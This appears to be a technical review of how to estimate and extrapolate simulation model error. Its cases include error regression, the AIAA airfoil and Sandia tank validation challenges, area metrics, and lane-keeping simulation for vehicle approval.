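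The method can reveal some of these gaps in advance. If the whole wall conducted 10% better, the heat flow would rise by 10 W/m² but neither thermometer reading would change. If the analyst varies the conductivity too, no pair of weights will reproduce all the changes. The tests therefore provide no information about part of what determines the heat flow, and Hills includes the mismatch in the uncertainty of the result.

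Large weights also magnify measurement errors. If each thermometer has an independent uncertainty of 0.5 K, the corrected heat flow is uncertain by about 7 W/m². With the thermometers 0.01 meters apart, the weights would be 100 and −100 and the uncertainty about 71 W/m². Hills compares two fitting methods. One accounts for this by minimizing the sum of the variance from the mismatch in behavior and the variance from uncertainty in the tests. The other, partial least squares regression, performed better in Hills's examples.

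This approach changes which tests count as close to the application point. In Hills's example of a traveling wave, a test elsewhere on the crest may represent a point on the crest better than a nearer test on the slope. Leverage depends only on the conditions, so it would not reflect this unless the regression already included the wave's shape.

Hills tries the method on simulated waves whose taller parts travel faster. The tests measure the wave's height at two positions, and the method uses these measurements to predict the flow past a third position farther along. When the models include all the physics, the method reproduces most of the true flow but not the full peak. When the tests do not involve the effect of height on speed, the analysis correctly shows that they leave an important part of the prediction unexamined.

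The results are worse when the model omits the effect of height but the experiments include it. The errors in wave height are then obvious, but Hills finds that using them to correct the predicted flow works poorly. Measuring the flow itself at one of the positions helps. If neither the models nor the experiments include the effect, the projected result is unrelated to the true value. The method therefore works best for models that have the dominant physics right and need a modest correction.

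### Scenarios that did not happen

Public health agencies and climate scientists often project what would happen under conditions that may never occur. If they do not occur, there is no measurement to test the projection against. *Assessing model error in counterfactual worlds* (Howerton and Lessler, 2025) compares three ways to estimate the error of such projections.

Suppose a model projected 10,000 hospitalizations in a state if 30% of people were vaccinated and 6,000 if 50% were. Actual coverage was 38%, and there were 9,000 hospitalizations. The simplest approach is to compare the outcome with the *nearest scenario*, 30%, by which the model appears to be 1,000 too high. Some of that difference arose because more people were vaccinated than the scenario assumed. If 30% coverage would have led to 10,400 hospitalizations, the model was 400 too low. The apparent error of 1,000 is the sum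 of this model error of −400 and the difference of 1,400 between hospitalizations at 30% and 38% coverage.

*Error regression* avoids this confusion by rerunning the model at the actual coverage. If the model gives 8,400 hospitalizations for 38% coverage, its error there is −600. The analyst repeats this for many states with different coverage, fits a curve to the errors, and uses it to find the expected error at 30%.

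The remaining approach is to *model the observations*. The analyst fits a statistical model of actual hospitalizations in all the states, based on coverage and other relevant factors, and uses it to estimate how many there would have been at 30% coverage. Subtracting that estimate from the projection gives the error.

Howerton and Lessler favor modeling the observations when a good statistical model is available. Causal inference has established methods for estimating what would have happened under other conditions, and the factors that affect hospitalizations are easier to identify than those that affect a model's errors. This approach also compares all the projection models with the same estimated outcome, whereas separate error regressions can imply a different outcome for each model. It doesn't require rerunning old models, which their developers might be tempted to improve with hindsight.

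Their simulation does not clearly support this preference. They generated outbreaks in 50 locations with vaccination coverage between 30% and 50%, and estimated the models' errors for scenarios at 30% and 50%. Using the nearest scenario gave biased results. The other two approaches estimated the average error about equally well, but error regression reproduced the full distribution of errors in 14 of 20 combinations of model and scenario, compared with 10 of 20 for modeling the observations. They counted a distribution as reproduced if a statistical test found no significant difference.

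The gap between 14 and 10 is weak evidence, because a mistake in the estimated observations affects every model at once. A clearer difference is that modeling the observations worked well only when the analyst knew how fast the disease spread in each location, while error regression did about as well without that information. The projection models already included how vaccination slows an epidemic, which the statistical model had to learn from the data. However, they had nearly the same structure as the simulated epidemics, and both scenarios lay at the edges of the observed coverage. The experiment therefore shows little about models with missing physics or about extrapolating far beyond the data.

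A more basic drawback of modeling the observations is that it makes the simulation redundant for correcting a new prediction. If the model predicts *m* and the statistical estimate of reality is *f*, the estimated error is *m* − *f*, and subtracting that from the prediction leaves *f*. The approach still makes sense for judging old projections.

Error regression can also fail to use the simulation's physics. If the model's output follows a straight line, a straight-line regression of the errors gives the same corrected prediction as a straight line fitted to the measurements. The nozzle example is close to this case because the model predicts about 85.3 K at both 10 and 20 MPa. Regressing the errors improves on regressing the measurements only when the model captures a pattern that the fitted curve cannot.

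### When error regression remains the practical choice

Error regression needs only a model's outputs and matching measurements, so engineers can use it on a supplier's program whose equations they cannot change. It also takes much less computation than a method that requires hundreds of simulations, and it applies equally to data-driven models.

Error regression is most defensible when the engineer has measured the output of interest under several conditions, the application point is not far outside them, and the model already accounts for most of the variation. If the cause of the error is unknown, Oliver and colleagues would say that no confident extrapolation is possible. An engineer who must still give a number can use a regression, but an assumed trend then replaces a physical explanation. Limiting the curvature of the error at least makes that assumption explicit. Hills warns that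 the corrected prediction may violate conservation laws that the original simulation obeyed, whatever trend the engineer assumes.

Engineers can combine the approaches when they understand only part of the error. Roy and Oberkampf did so for the nozzle, using the flow equations to account for possible turbulence and the regression to account for errors of unknown cause.

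## Tests on constructed problems

An application point has no measurement, so nobody can check whether a 95% interval contains the truth there. Researchers therefore construct problems in which a formula or a detailed simulation stands in for reality. They generate a few noisy measurements from the stand-in, and an analyst uses them to estimate a cruder model's error under other conditions. The estimate can then be checked because the stand-in gives the true value everywhere. The oscillator in the previous section was a problem of this kind, but it had only one prediction to check.

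A good interval contains the true value and is narrow, since intervals too wide to use could reach 100% coverage. Measuring coverage takes many cases. Even if 12 independent intervals all contain the true value, the method's long-run coverage could be as low as 78%, at 95% confidence. Distinguishing 95% coverage from 90% takes about 260 cases, which few physical test programs could afford.

### An airfoil example

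The American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA) has organized a challenge problem about a wing section with a hinged flap. Davis and Renganathan (2026), in *A Bayesian latent Gaussian process framework for aerodynamic uncertainty quantification*, list seven lift coefficients that the organizers supplied as the truth. (A *lift coefficient* is the lift adjusted for air speed, air density and wing area, so it has no units.)

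These values make it possible to try out error regression on a crude model. Thin airfoil theory treats the wing section as a thin curved line in frictionless air. For this section, it gives a lift coefficient of

*C* = 0.228 + 0.1097*α* + 0.0725*β*

where *α* is the angle at which the wing meets the air (the *angle of attack*) and *β* is the flap angle, both in degrees.

| Angle of attack | Flap angle | True lift coefficient | Thin airfoil theory | Error |
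|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0° | 0.214 | 0.228 | 0.014 |
| 5° | 0° | 0.737 | 0.776 | 0.039 |
| 10° | 0° | 1.209 | 1.324 | 0.115 |
| 0° | 5° | 0.536 | 0.590 | 0.054 |
| 0° | 10° | 0.836 | 0.952 | 0.116 |
| 5° | 5° | 1.041 | 1.138 | 0.097 |
| −5° | −5° | −0.644 | −0.683 | −0.039 |

The organizers give the true values an uncertainty of ±0.009, which is too small to explain most of these errors. One can test the regression by leaving out a test at the edge of the range, fitting a linear trend in both angles to the other six errors, and predicting the omitted error.

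| Test left out | True error | Estimate with 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10° angle of attack, 0° flap | 0.115 | 0.063 ± 0.060 |
| 0° angle of attack, 10° flap | 0.116 | 0.080 ± 0.092 |
| −5° angle of attack, −5° flap | −0.039 | −0.097 ± 0.095 |

All three intervals contain the true error, though the first barely does. The true error is above the estimate in every case, which suggests that the trend curves upward. In the first case, correcting the prediction gives an interval 0.12 wide, while widening its interval instead gives one 0.25 wide. Both contain the true lift, so correction does better here, but three cases are far too few to say how often it would.

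### The modified area metric

The original area metric adds up the gaps between the simulated and measured distributions without regard to sign. The modified metric keeps two areas. One, *d*⁺, is the area where the measured values are higher than the simulated ones, and the other, *d*⁻, is the area where they are lower. Choudhary and colleagues use these to find how far reality may lie from the model's output in each direction. Their formulas are equivalent to

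allowance above = *d*⁺ + *g*

allowance below = *d*⁻ + *g*

*g* = (*F* − 1)(*d*⁺ + *d*⁻)/2

where *F* is a safety factor that depends on the number of measurements, *k*:

*F* = 1.25 + 3.3/∛*k*

If *F* were 1 and all the disagreement were in one direction, the interval would run from the model's prediction to the corrected one. A larger *F* extends the interval equally at both ends.

In the nozzle example, the model's predictions were too warm at 10 MPa, so *d*⁻ is about 2.89 K and *d*⁺ is close to zero. The original metric allows 2.89 K in each direction however many measurements there are. The table shows what the modified metric would allow if the areas stayed the same while the number of measurements changed.

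| Measurements | Safety factor *F* | Allowance below (K) | Allowance above (K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.87 | 7.0 | 4.1 |
| 10 | 2.78 | 5.5 | 2.6 |
| 100 | 1.96 | 4.3 | 1.4 |
| Very many | 1.25 | 3.3 | 0.4 |

With ten measurements, the modified metric's interval extends almost twice as far as the original's on the side where the tests found the error, and slightly less far on the other side. The modified interval is narrower overall only when data are plentiful.

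The modified metric still depends on differences in spread as well as on bias. Eça, Dowding and Roache (2022), in *On the Failure of the Area Metric for Validation Exercises*, examine how the shapes of the two distributions affect the area metric. Suppose the nozzle model had the right average temperature, but its standard deviation was 2.84 K and that of the measurements was 2.2 K. For normal distributions, the area would be about 0.5 K, split evenly between the two directions. With ten measurements, the modified metric would allow for an error of 0.7 K in either direction.

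### Whiting's comparison of four methods

*Assessment of Model Validation, Calibration, and Prediction Approaches* (Whiting, 2019), a master's thesis at Virginia Tech, compares methods on a constructed problem much like the airfoil example above. Detailed flow simulations of a multi-element airfoil, a wing section made of separate parts, stand in for reality and supply the synthetic measurements. The model under test uses thin airfoil theory to predict the lift coefficient and the moment coefficient (which describes the air's tendency to pitch the wing up or down) at various angles of attack and flap angles.

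Whiting tests four methods:

- the original area metric
- the modified area metric, with confidence intervals to allow for small samples
- the validation uncertainty from ASME's V&V 20 standard
- a discrepancy term that the analyst updates with Bayes' theorem.

Each method had to enclose the true value as tightly as possible at conditions with and without synthetic measurements. The modified area metric generally did best when data were sparse or the extrapolation was large. The Bayesian discrepancy term did best when many measurements covered the application domain.

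The confidence intervals in Whiting's version serve the same purpose as the safety factor *F*. For example, the ten nozzle measurements at 10 MPa have a standard error of about 0.7 K, so a 95% confidence interval for their true average extends 1.6 K either way. The model's bias at that pressure could therefore be anywhere from 1.3 to 4.5 K. An interval that allows for the larger figure is less likely to miss the true value because of an unlucky sample.

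How the methods treat the model's bias largely explains the ranking. The modified metric never subtracts the bias. Even with unlimited measurements at 10 MPa, its interval for the nozzle would be 3.6 K wide, because it must extend from the uncorrected prediction to beyond the corrected one. A discrepancy term estimates and subtracts the bias, so its interval can shrink almost to nothing where tests are closely spaced.

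Far from the tests, a typical discrepancy term returns to zero while the model's error may keep growing. Thin airfoil theory is therefore a hard case for it, since the theory's error grew with both angles in the example above. The modified metric is safer here because it makes a large allowance on both sides and does not rely on a correction. An engineer who has three tests and wants to extrapolate from 12 to 20 MPa is in the situation that favored the modified metric.

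Christopher Roy, who co-wrote both the original framework and the tank study that used the modified metric, chaired Whiting's thesis committee. That is a reason for another group to repeat the comparison, although the rival Bayesian method did do better under some conditions. The comparison also covers only one type of wing section and one simple theory. For a model whose error levels off outside the tested range, the discrepancy term might do better even with few tests.

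### Predicting withheld values

The AIAA challenge also tests the discrepancy term. Participants had to predict lift, drag and pitching moment at four more combinations of angle of attack and flap angle. The organizers later released an interval for each true value. The model was XFOIL, a fast program for simulating flow, including the effect of friction.

Davis and Renganathan ran XFOIL at 100 conditions, fitted a Gaussian process to the results, and added a second Gaussian process as the discrepancy term. They changed the usual procedure in two ways. First, they estimated the most likely true angles in the seven tests instead of using the nominal ones, because the angles were slightly uncertain (by 0.02° for the angle of attack and 0.1° for the flap). Second, they made the spread of the corrected prediction at each test match the stated uncertainty of the true value, instead of matching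 only the average.

They then drew 10,000 predicted values for each of the 12 released intervals and counted how many fell inside the interval. Since they treat each released interval as a 95% interval, the ideal score is 95%. A prediction with the right center but twice the right spread would score about 67%, and one with half the right spread would score almost 100%. The method's 12 scores were between 94.2% and 95.8%. Three of the cases, one for each coefficient, were at a flap angle of 15°, although no test had a flap angle above 10°.

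A simpler version that matched only the averages did worse. At 7° angle of attack and 15° of flap, most of its drag values were too high and many of its lift values were too low. At some other points, its predictions lay inside the released interval but were much too narrow.

These results look more favorable to the discrepancy term than Whiting's, but the extrapolation was mild. For a straight-line trend in both angles, the point at 7° and 15° has a leverage of 1.4, compared with a maximum of 0.78 among the seven tests. The nozzle's application point has a leverage of 8.76. XFOIL also includes much of the physics that thin airfoil theory omits, so the discrepancy term has less to correct.

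The test was not blind either, because the organizers had released the intervals before the paper appeared, though Davis and Renganathan used them only to assess their predictions. Two versions of the same method gave quite different answers at the hardest point, and an engineer without the released intervals would have had to choose between them on theoretical grounds.

Another team, from the University of Liverpool, entered the challenge using intervals instead of probability distributions. According to PyUncertainNumber's *VV&UQ framework*, the team combined interval predictor models with Gaussian processes and neural networks. It also made a separate allowance for extrapolation, and considered the result a practical balance between thoroughness and the amount of computation.

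### The Sandia storage tanks

In the airfoil problems, an analyst estimates one error at a time, but a real decision usually involves many uncertain quantities and several kinds of test. Sandia National Laboratories constructed such a problem for a workshop in 2014. Hu (2014), in *The 2014 Sandia Verification and Validation Challenge Workshop*, lists workshops in 2002, 2006 and 2008 as its predecessors.

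A fictional company stores liquid under pressure in 450 tanks. During a routine test, one tank exceeded a safety specification but did not break. The company wants to know whether it can keep using its tanks for a few years while it orders replacements. A tank counts as failed if the highest stress in its wall exceeds the steel's *yield strength*, the stress at which the steel deforms permanently. The company tolerates a failure probability of one in a thousand.

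In *The 2014 Sandia Verification and Validation Challenge*, Hu and Orient (2016) gave teams data, a safety requirement and a computer model. They designed the problem so that teams could demonstrate a variety of approaches. The data came from only six tanks, and the yield strength measurements came from ten places on a single tank. The tests measured how far the tank walls moved, but not the stress in them.

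Choudhary and colleagues therefore needed several steps to estimate the model's error in stress:

1. They used the model to find a relation between wall movement and stress, then converted the measured movements into stresses.
2. They simulated each test many times with uncertain inputs and noted where each converted stress fell in the simulated distribution, for example at the 80th percentile.
3. They simulated the tank at the pressure and liquid composition of interest and read off the stresses at the same percentiles. This technique, called *u-pooling*, let them combine results from different tests.
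4. They calculated the modified area metric from the ten stresses they obtained this way.

The resulting areas were 2,210 pounds per square inch (psi) for *d*⁺ and 21 psi for *d*⁻, so the model's stresses were almost always too low. The team's model-form uncertainty ran from 1,878 psi below the simulated stresses to 4,067 psi above them. (The formulas give slightly larger allowances, of about 2,010 and 4,200 psi.)

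The team did not fit an error regression. It suggested calculating the metric at several liquid heights and interpolating, but it applied the value for 51 inches of liquid to a tank with 50 inches. The larger extrapolation was in pressure, from about 63 and 65 psi in the two tests behind the metric to the tank's operating pressure of 73.5 psi. U-pooling extrapolates by assuming that a result at a given percentile in the test would be at the same percentile in use. No measurement used in the calculation checks that assumption at the higher pressure.

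Converting movement to stress has a similar weakness. If the model's relation between the two is wrong, the error affects both the converted measurements and the simulated stresses, so much of it may cancel in the comparison. The metric can then understate the error in the model's stresses.

After widening the probability box, the team found a failure probability between 0 and 0.0034 and concluded that the tanks were unsafe. This conclusion depended on the allowance for model-form uncertainty. Moving the team's published stress curve back by 4,067 psi and reading it the same way gives a highest failure probability of about 0.0003, which would meet the requirement.

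The way the team read the curves also affected the verdict. The team used the point where the curve for the highest stresses crosses the curve for the lowest yield strengths, at about 39,500 psi. There is a 0.34% chance that the stress is above that point and a 0.34% chance that the yield strength is below it. But a tank fails only if its stress exceeds its own strength. If stress and strength vary independently, the same two curves give a failure probability of about 0.02%, well within the requirement. If they could be related in any way, the probability could be as high as about 0.6%. The published figure lies between these, and whether the tanks pass depends on an assumption about how stress and strength are related, which strength measurements from one tank can't check.

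The other teams' answers also show how much such choices matter. *A Case Study in V&V and Decision Support*, Sandia's summary of the challenge, reports that the predicted failure probabilities varied by orders of magnitude, even though all the teams had the same data and the same model. Some teams recommended replacing the tanks, some recommended keeping them, and some made no decision. The predictions differ too much to all be accurate, but the spread alone doesn't identify which ones are.

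Computing time limits how carefully a team can explore these choices. The supplied program ran almost instantly, but it imitated a much slower one. Choudhary and colleagues calculated that their analysis would have taken about 1.6 million processor hours with the slower program. Another response, *ASME V&V challenge problem*, dealt with this by using a *surrogate*, a fast approximation of the model, for its analysis.

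### Machine-learning methods outside their training range

Newer methods might extrapolate better than straight-line regression. In *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026) compare four of them on a constructed curve with one input. They train each method on samples from a limited range of the input and test it inside and outside that range.

One method was a Gaussian process, and another was a *Bayesian neural network*, which uses a probability distribution over the network's parameters instead of a single set of values. The *repulsive ensemble* consisted of several networks penalized during training for being too similar, so that their disagreement would indicate uncertainty. The last method, *conformal prediction*, set the width of its intervals from an ordinary network's errors on data held back from training.

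Inside the training range, all four methods had close to the stated coverage, whether the interval was meant to contain 50% or 95% of new values. When Haußmann and colleagues included points outside the range, the coverage of all four clearly differed from the stated level. They also divided each error by the method's stated standard deviation. The results should have had a spread of about 1, and they did inside the training range. With the outside points included, the spread grew for every method because the errors increased more than the stated standard deviations.

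The coverage reported for the wider test combines points inside and outside the training range, so it understates the problem outside that range. For example, if half the points were outside, and coverage was 70% overall and 95% inside, coverage outside would be only 45%.

Conformal prediction has a mathematical guarantee of coverage only if the new cases come from the same population as the held-back data. The other methods rely more visibly on assumptions. A Gaussian process extrapolates according to its correlation rule, and a neural network according to its design and training. Haußmann and colleagues note that a Gaussian process with a carefully chosen rule can do better than the others in mild extrapolation, as the AIAA results would suggest, but they find that no method gives reliable coverage there without further assumptions.

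Their networks learned a curve directly, not the error of a physical model. An error regression also learns a curve, with the errors as its data, so replacing the straight line with a neural network would not by itself make the interval at 20 MPa trustworthy.

### How the choice of truth affects the score

The person who constructs a problem chooses how the model's error behaves outside the tested range, and this choice can decide whether a method succeeds. The earlier nozzle case had eleven tests between 7 and 12 MPa and a random scatter of 0.1 K. Suppose its true error is a straight line plus *cx*², where *x* is the pressure in MPa. The table gives the approximate coverage at 20 MPa of the nominal 95% interval from the straight-line fit, for different values of *c*. The middle column shows how far the true error at 9.5 MPa, the middle of the tested range, lies from a straight line between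 its values at 7 and 12 MPa.

| Curvature coefficient *c* | Bend within the tested range (K) | Coverage at 20 MPa |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 95% |
| 0.002 | 0.01 | 86% |
| 0.005 | 0.03 | 43% |
| 0.01 | 0.06 | 1 to 2% |

Every bend in the table is smaller than the scatter in a single test, so the four problems would look much the same to an analyst. Yet a researcher who chose *c* = 0 could correctly report that error regression works as claimed for that problem, and one who chose *c* = 0.01 that it almost always fails.

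Whiting's approach is less open to this objection than a formula would be, because the error comes from the physics that thin airfoil theory leaves out, and nobody had to choose its shape directly. But the detailed simulation used as the truth is also a model. If it predicts the wrong place for the air to separate from the wing, for example, the error calculated from it will be wrong in just the conditions where extrapolation is hardest. The simulation also can't include a process that nobody has thought of.

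Synthetic measurements also tend to be cleaner than real ones. A researcher usually draws the noise for each test independently from a known distribution. In a laboratory, several tests may share a miscalibrated instrument, and the recorded conditions may be wrong by more than the stated tolerance. The AIAA problem includes uncertain test conditions, but participants know how large the uncertainties are.

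Researchers can therefore use constructed problems to show that a method fails under particular assumptions and to rank methods when the truth has a certain shape. They need measurements from physical systems to find out how often real models have errors as gentle as those in the table's first two rows.

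## Studies with measurements from physical systems

Few researchers have fitted an error regression to physical measurements, and even fewer have then taken new measurements to check the estimated error. The main cases come from forestry, impact testing and vehicle engineering.

A *stand simulator* predicts how a group of trees will grow, and a forest manager may plan a harvest around its estimate of timber volume. In an early study, *Regression methodology for estimating model prediction error*, Reynolds and Chung (1986) used regression to put intervals around the error in that estimate. The manager would be extrapolating for a stand older or denser than any that foresters have measured.

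### Foam under impact

*Estimating the Error in Simulation Prediction Over the Design Space* (Shinn, Hemez and Doebling, 2003) models an experiment in which a foam pad was held between a steel cylinder and a carriage. The experimenters dropped the assembly and recorded the peak acceleration of the cylinder and the time the shock took to reach it. They used pads a quarter or half an inch thick and drop heights of 13 or 155 inches, and tested each of the four combinations five or ten times, for 30 impacts in all.

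The model treats the assembly as a mass on a nonlinear spring. Shinn and colleagues tuned it to the impacts with the thin pad and the low drop, then used it unchanged for the other three configurations. They fitted the model's errors as a function of pad thickness and drop height. Since nobody knew the shape of this function, they tried four polynomials, gave each a probability, and used Bayes' theorem to update the probabilities according to how well each polynomial fitted the errors.

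| Form of the error regression | Coefficients | Probability before the fit | Probability after the fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 3 | 30% | 1.5% |
| Bilinear (linear plus thickness times height) | 4 | 30% | 42.2% |
| Quadratic | 6 | 30% | 42.2% |
| Cubic | 10 | 10% | 14.1% |

Shinn and colleagues' data count against the linear form but can't distinguish between the bilinear, quadratic and cubic forms. Each of these three has at least as many coefficients as there are configurations, so each can pass through all four errors. Their probabilities all rose by a factor of 1.4, and the cubic ended up a third as probable as each of the other two only because it started that way. The paper nevertheless concludes that the bilinear and quadratic forms are the most appropriate.

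Like the parabola through the three nozzle points, these forms fit the errors exactly, leaving no scatter from which to calculate a prediction interval. Shinn and colleagues therefore used the scatter among repeated impacts. They picked one impact at random from each of the four configurations, fitted the polynomial to their errors, and repeated this a thousand times. The spread of the fitted curves shows how much the estimated error depends on which impacts the experimenters happened to record. For peak acceleration, the spread grew with drop height but hardly changed with pad thickness.

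The final result mixes all four polynomials, and its intervals are narrow near the tested configurations and wider between them. Shinn and colleagues point out that uncertainty about the error tends to grow away from the tests, although the error itself does not necessarily grow. The bilinear form alone would not produce this pattern, because at the center of the range it gives the average of the four errors. Random variation partly cancels in that average, so the estimate is more certain there than at a typical corner. The widening must therefore come largely from disagreement among the polynomials, and its size depends on the probabilities the analysts chose at the start.

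Every estimate in this study is an interpolation, because the four configurations are the corners of the region that Shinn and colleagues wanted to cover. However, the high drop has about 12 times the energy of the low one, and they ran no tests in between. If the foam behaved differently at some intermediate height, the regression would not show it. They also did not test the regression on a configuration left out of the fit.

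The poor fit of the linear form does provide some evidence about extrapolation. Suppose the experimenters had tested only three of the corners and extended a flat plane through those errors to the fourth. The plane would have missed the fourth error by four times as much as the linear form misses each corner when fitted to all four by least squares. Three tests could not have revealed that the effect of drop height on the error depended on the thickness of the pad.

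### An electric car on a dynamometer

Danquah, Riedmaier and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Validation Framework for Automotive Vehicle Simulations Using Uncertainty Learning*, tested a prototype electric car on a roller dynamometer, a test stand where the wheels turn rollers while the car stays in place. They measured ten configurations of the car, three times each, and calculated the simulation's error for each configuration. Following the learn, infer and combine scheme, they trained a model of the error on the ten results, predicted the error for new configurations, and added the predicted error to the simulation's probability box.

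A car has many more conditions than a nozzle. Danquah and colleagues list 15 quantities for the car and the test stand, including speed, mass, tire pressure and motor efficiency. A linear trend fitted to ten configurations can include at most eight of these, which leaves one degree of freedom, as in the nozzle example. A trend in three conditions would leave six degrees of freedom and give a much narrower interval. The analyst therefore has to decide in advance which conditions affect the error. The regression also cannot account for a condition that stayed the same in all the tests.

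Danquah and colleagues match each part of the widened probability box with a remedy. Engineers can measure poorly known parameters more precisely, control the test stand more tightly, build a more detailed model and validate it in more configurations, or use finer steps in the calculation.

Danquah and colleagues also checked their framework with additional tests, making theirs the only one of the engineering studies to compare its predictions with new physical measurements. They list the inability to extrapolate a model's reliability among the main weaknesses of conventional validation, and claim that learning the uncertainty solves this problem. One prototype on one test stand is limited evidence for such a broad claim. A few extra configurations can expose a badly wrong error model, but they can't establish 95% coverage or show that the trend continues far outside the tested range.

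### Lane keeping on German roads

The Munich researchers also applied error regression to the approval of automated driving functions in *Model Validation and Scenario Selection for Virtual-Based Homologation of Automated Vehicles* (Riedmaier, Schneider and colleagues, 2020). They tried out a simulation-based approval using a test from United Nations regulation R-79, which covers cars with lane-keeping assistance. In this test, the driver briefly lets go of the steering wheel in a curve, and the car must not touch the lane markings. The manufacturer has to show that the car passes over its whole range of speeds and sideways (lateral) accelerations. Engineers currently run the test on the road.

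The researchers drove a test car through 17 scenarios, each with its own combination of speed and lateral acceleration, on curves of a motorway and a federal road. They repeated every scenario at least once and drove some more than ten times. They also ran the same scenarios in a simulation that included some of the car's real hardware. In each run, they recorded the smallest distance between the edge of the car and a lane marking, and counted a distance of zero as a failure.

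The direction of the error matters here. If the real car comes closer to the line than the simulated one, the simulation could lead to the approval of an unsafe car. If the real car stays farther away, the simulation is merely pessimistic. Riedmaier and colleagues therefore calculated a separate area for each direction, much as the modified area metric does, and fitted a regression to each:

*ê* = *w*₀ + *w*₁*v* + *w*₂*a*

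Here *v* is the speed, *a* is the lateral acceleration, and least squares determines the three coefficients. They added the half-width of a 95% prediction interval to each estimate, computed with the formula given earlier for several conditions. Seventeen scenarios and three coefficients leave 14 degrees of freedom, so *t* is 2.14.

The errors in the dangerous direction were mostly zero and never more than 0.04 meters. The pessimistic errors were mostly between 0.1 and 0.3 meters, because the real car kept closer to the middle of the lane than the simulated one. The half-width of the prediction interval added about 0.2 meters to the pessimistic errors, for a total allowance of 0.3 to 0.5 meters. That half-width implies a scatter of roughly 0.09 meters around the fitted plane, which is large compared with the errors. In the nozzle example, a scatter of 0.7 K made the interval useless. The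 interval here is still usable because there are 17 tests instead of three and most of the new scenarios lie close to them.

The interval for the dangerous errors contained 16 of the 17 values. The same 17 values determined the interval, so this is weaker evidence of its coverage than the same result on new tests would be. Even 16 of 17 new tests would be compatible with a long-run coverage as low as 71%. The formula also assumes normally distributed scatter, but most of these errors are exactly zero and a few are larger. The value outside the interval is almost certainly one of the larger errors, which are the ones that matter for safety.

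### What the regression adds to a tolerance check

Car makers usually validate a simulation by comparing it with some road tests. If the differences are within a set tolerance, they then use the simulation as though it had no error. Riedmaier and colleagues consider this risky because even an error within the tolerance can lead to a wrong decision about a car that barely passes.

If the tolerance were 0.05 meters, the largest dangerous error, 0.04 meters, would be acceptable. The manufacturer could simulate a new curve in which the car stays 0.02 meters from the line and record a pass, although an error of 0.04 meters would put the real car 0.02 meters over the line. With an error regression, the engineer subtracts the estimated error and its uncertainty from the simulated distance before deciding. A car that stays 0.3 meters from the line still passes, but one that stays 0.02 meters from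 it may not.

A tolerance can also be too strict. If the limit of 0.05 meters applied in both directions, the manufacturer would have to reject the simulation because of its pessimistic errors of up to 0.3 meters. These errors don't make a simulated pass less trustworthy. With separate regressions for the two directions, the manufacturer can still use the simulation to show that the car is safe in some scenarios, even though the simulation is too inaccurate to show that the car is unsafe in others.

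The regression also gives a separate allowance for each new scenario, while a tolerance is normally a single number for the whole range. In this study the difference was small, because the dangerous errors showed almost no trend with speed or lateral acceleration.

### The decisions it changed

To get new scenarios, Riedmaier and colleagues simulated the car driving the same roads at arbitrary speeds and picked out 62 stretches that met the regulation's conditions. The car passed in 30 and failed in 32. Allowing for the estimated error changed only one of these decisions. It must have changed from a pass to a fail, because the allowance can only bring the worst-case distance closer to the line.

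The small effect is reassuring about the simulation's dangerous errors, but the approval decisions were still poor. Counting a scenario as passed if the car passed at least half of its runs, the simulated car passed 10 of the 17 scenarios with road tests and the real car passed 16. So the car failed at least six scenarios in simulation that it passed on the road. Many of the 32 failures among the new scenarios may be wrong in the same way, and widening the interval cannot turn any of them into a pass.

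Correcting the bias might reverse some of them. If the simulated car just touches the line, the regression suggests that the real car would stay 0.1 to 0.3 meters away. Allowing for the half-width of about 0.2 meters, the worst case would be between 0.1 meters over the line and 0.1 meters inside it. Even with the correction, the engineer could show only in some of these scenarios that the car passes. Riedmaier and colleagues did not correct the predictions. They passed the results to the simulation's developers, who were working to reduce the error at its source.

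The failures also suggest that the regression may lack a relevant condition. The simulated car passed 59% of the 17 planned scenarios but 48% of the 62 new ones. With so few scenarios, the difference could be chance, but Riedmaier and colleagues attribute it to the long simulated drives, since the assistant was not designed to drive for long without a driver's help. If they are right, what happens before a curve affects how well the car holds its lane. The simulation's error could also depend on this, and a regression on speed and lateral acceleration would not account for it.

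The study includes some extrapolation. The road tests left gaps at low speeds and low lateral accelerations, and the simulated drives went further into that region, for example with a curve at 81 kilometers per hour and 35% of the maximum lateral acceleration. The extrapolation was toward easier conditions, since both the real and the simulated car stayed farther from the line at lower speeds and in gentler curves. Extending a regression from moderate curves to the sharpest ones is riskier, because the car has less room for error there.

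Riedmaier and colleagues did not drive the 62 new scenarios on the road, so nobody knows whether the estimated errors were right. The road recordings from the original tests are confidential, according to the documentation for Riedmaier's software (VVUQ Framework, *Examples*), so other researchers cannot easily check the regression on those tests either.

### A check against a second simulation

Riedmaier, Schneider and colleagues (2021) did compare their approval decisions with known answers in *Non-deterministic model validation methodology for simulation-based safety assessment of automated vehicles*, which again used the lane-keeping regulation. They sorted the decisions into a *confusion matrix*, a table that counts correct passes, correct failures, wrong passes and wrong failures. The method identified a systematic error in the simulation across several scenarios.

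A confusion matrix is a sensible way to judge an error regression used to make a decision. An interval can miss the true distance by several centimeters without changing the verdict if the car is far from the line, but a much smaller miss can produce a wrong pass if the car is close to it. Wrong passes and wrong failures also have very different consequences, and a single coverage figure does not distinguish between them.

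However, VVUQ Framework explains that the study compared two simulations with deliberately injected faults, so the known answers were not measured on a road. The study therefore belongs with the constructed problems of the previous section and does not show how often the errors of a real lane-keeping simulation follow a linear trend.

### Vehicle approval in 2025 and 2026

Regulators have since moved closer to accepting simulations. Hnilica (2026), in *Automotive Simulation Credibility Experience*, described a pilot project on frontal crashes and work toward general European rules that would allow simulation in vehicle approval, probably with exceptions such as emissions. Hnilica works for TÜV SÜD, the certification company whose automotive arm funded the 2020 lane-keeping study. According to the survey *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), United Nations guidelines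 on automated driving recommend comparing virtual tests with physical ones and justifying any extrapolation beyond the validation scenarios.

An error regression could provide part of that justification, but recent work in this field focuses on agreement under tested conditions. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have predicted a vehicle simulation's error for new tests and then run those tests.

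*VP-AutoTest* (2025) presents a platform that combines virtual and physical driving tests, and finds close agreement with real driving. The absolute error stays small but rises as the scenarios become more complex. Using regression to extend that trend to scenarios more complex than any tested would require a numerical scale for complexity, and there is no obvious one. Speed and lateral acceleration were much easier to use because they are physical quantities.

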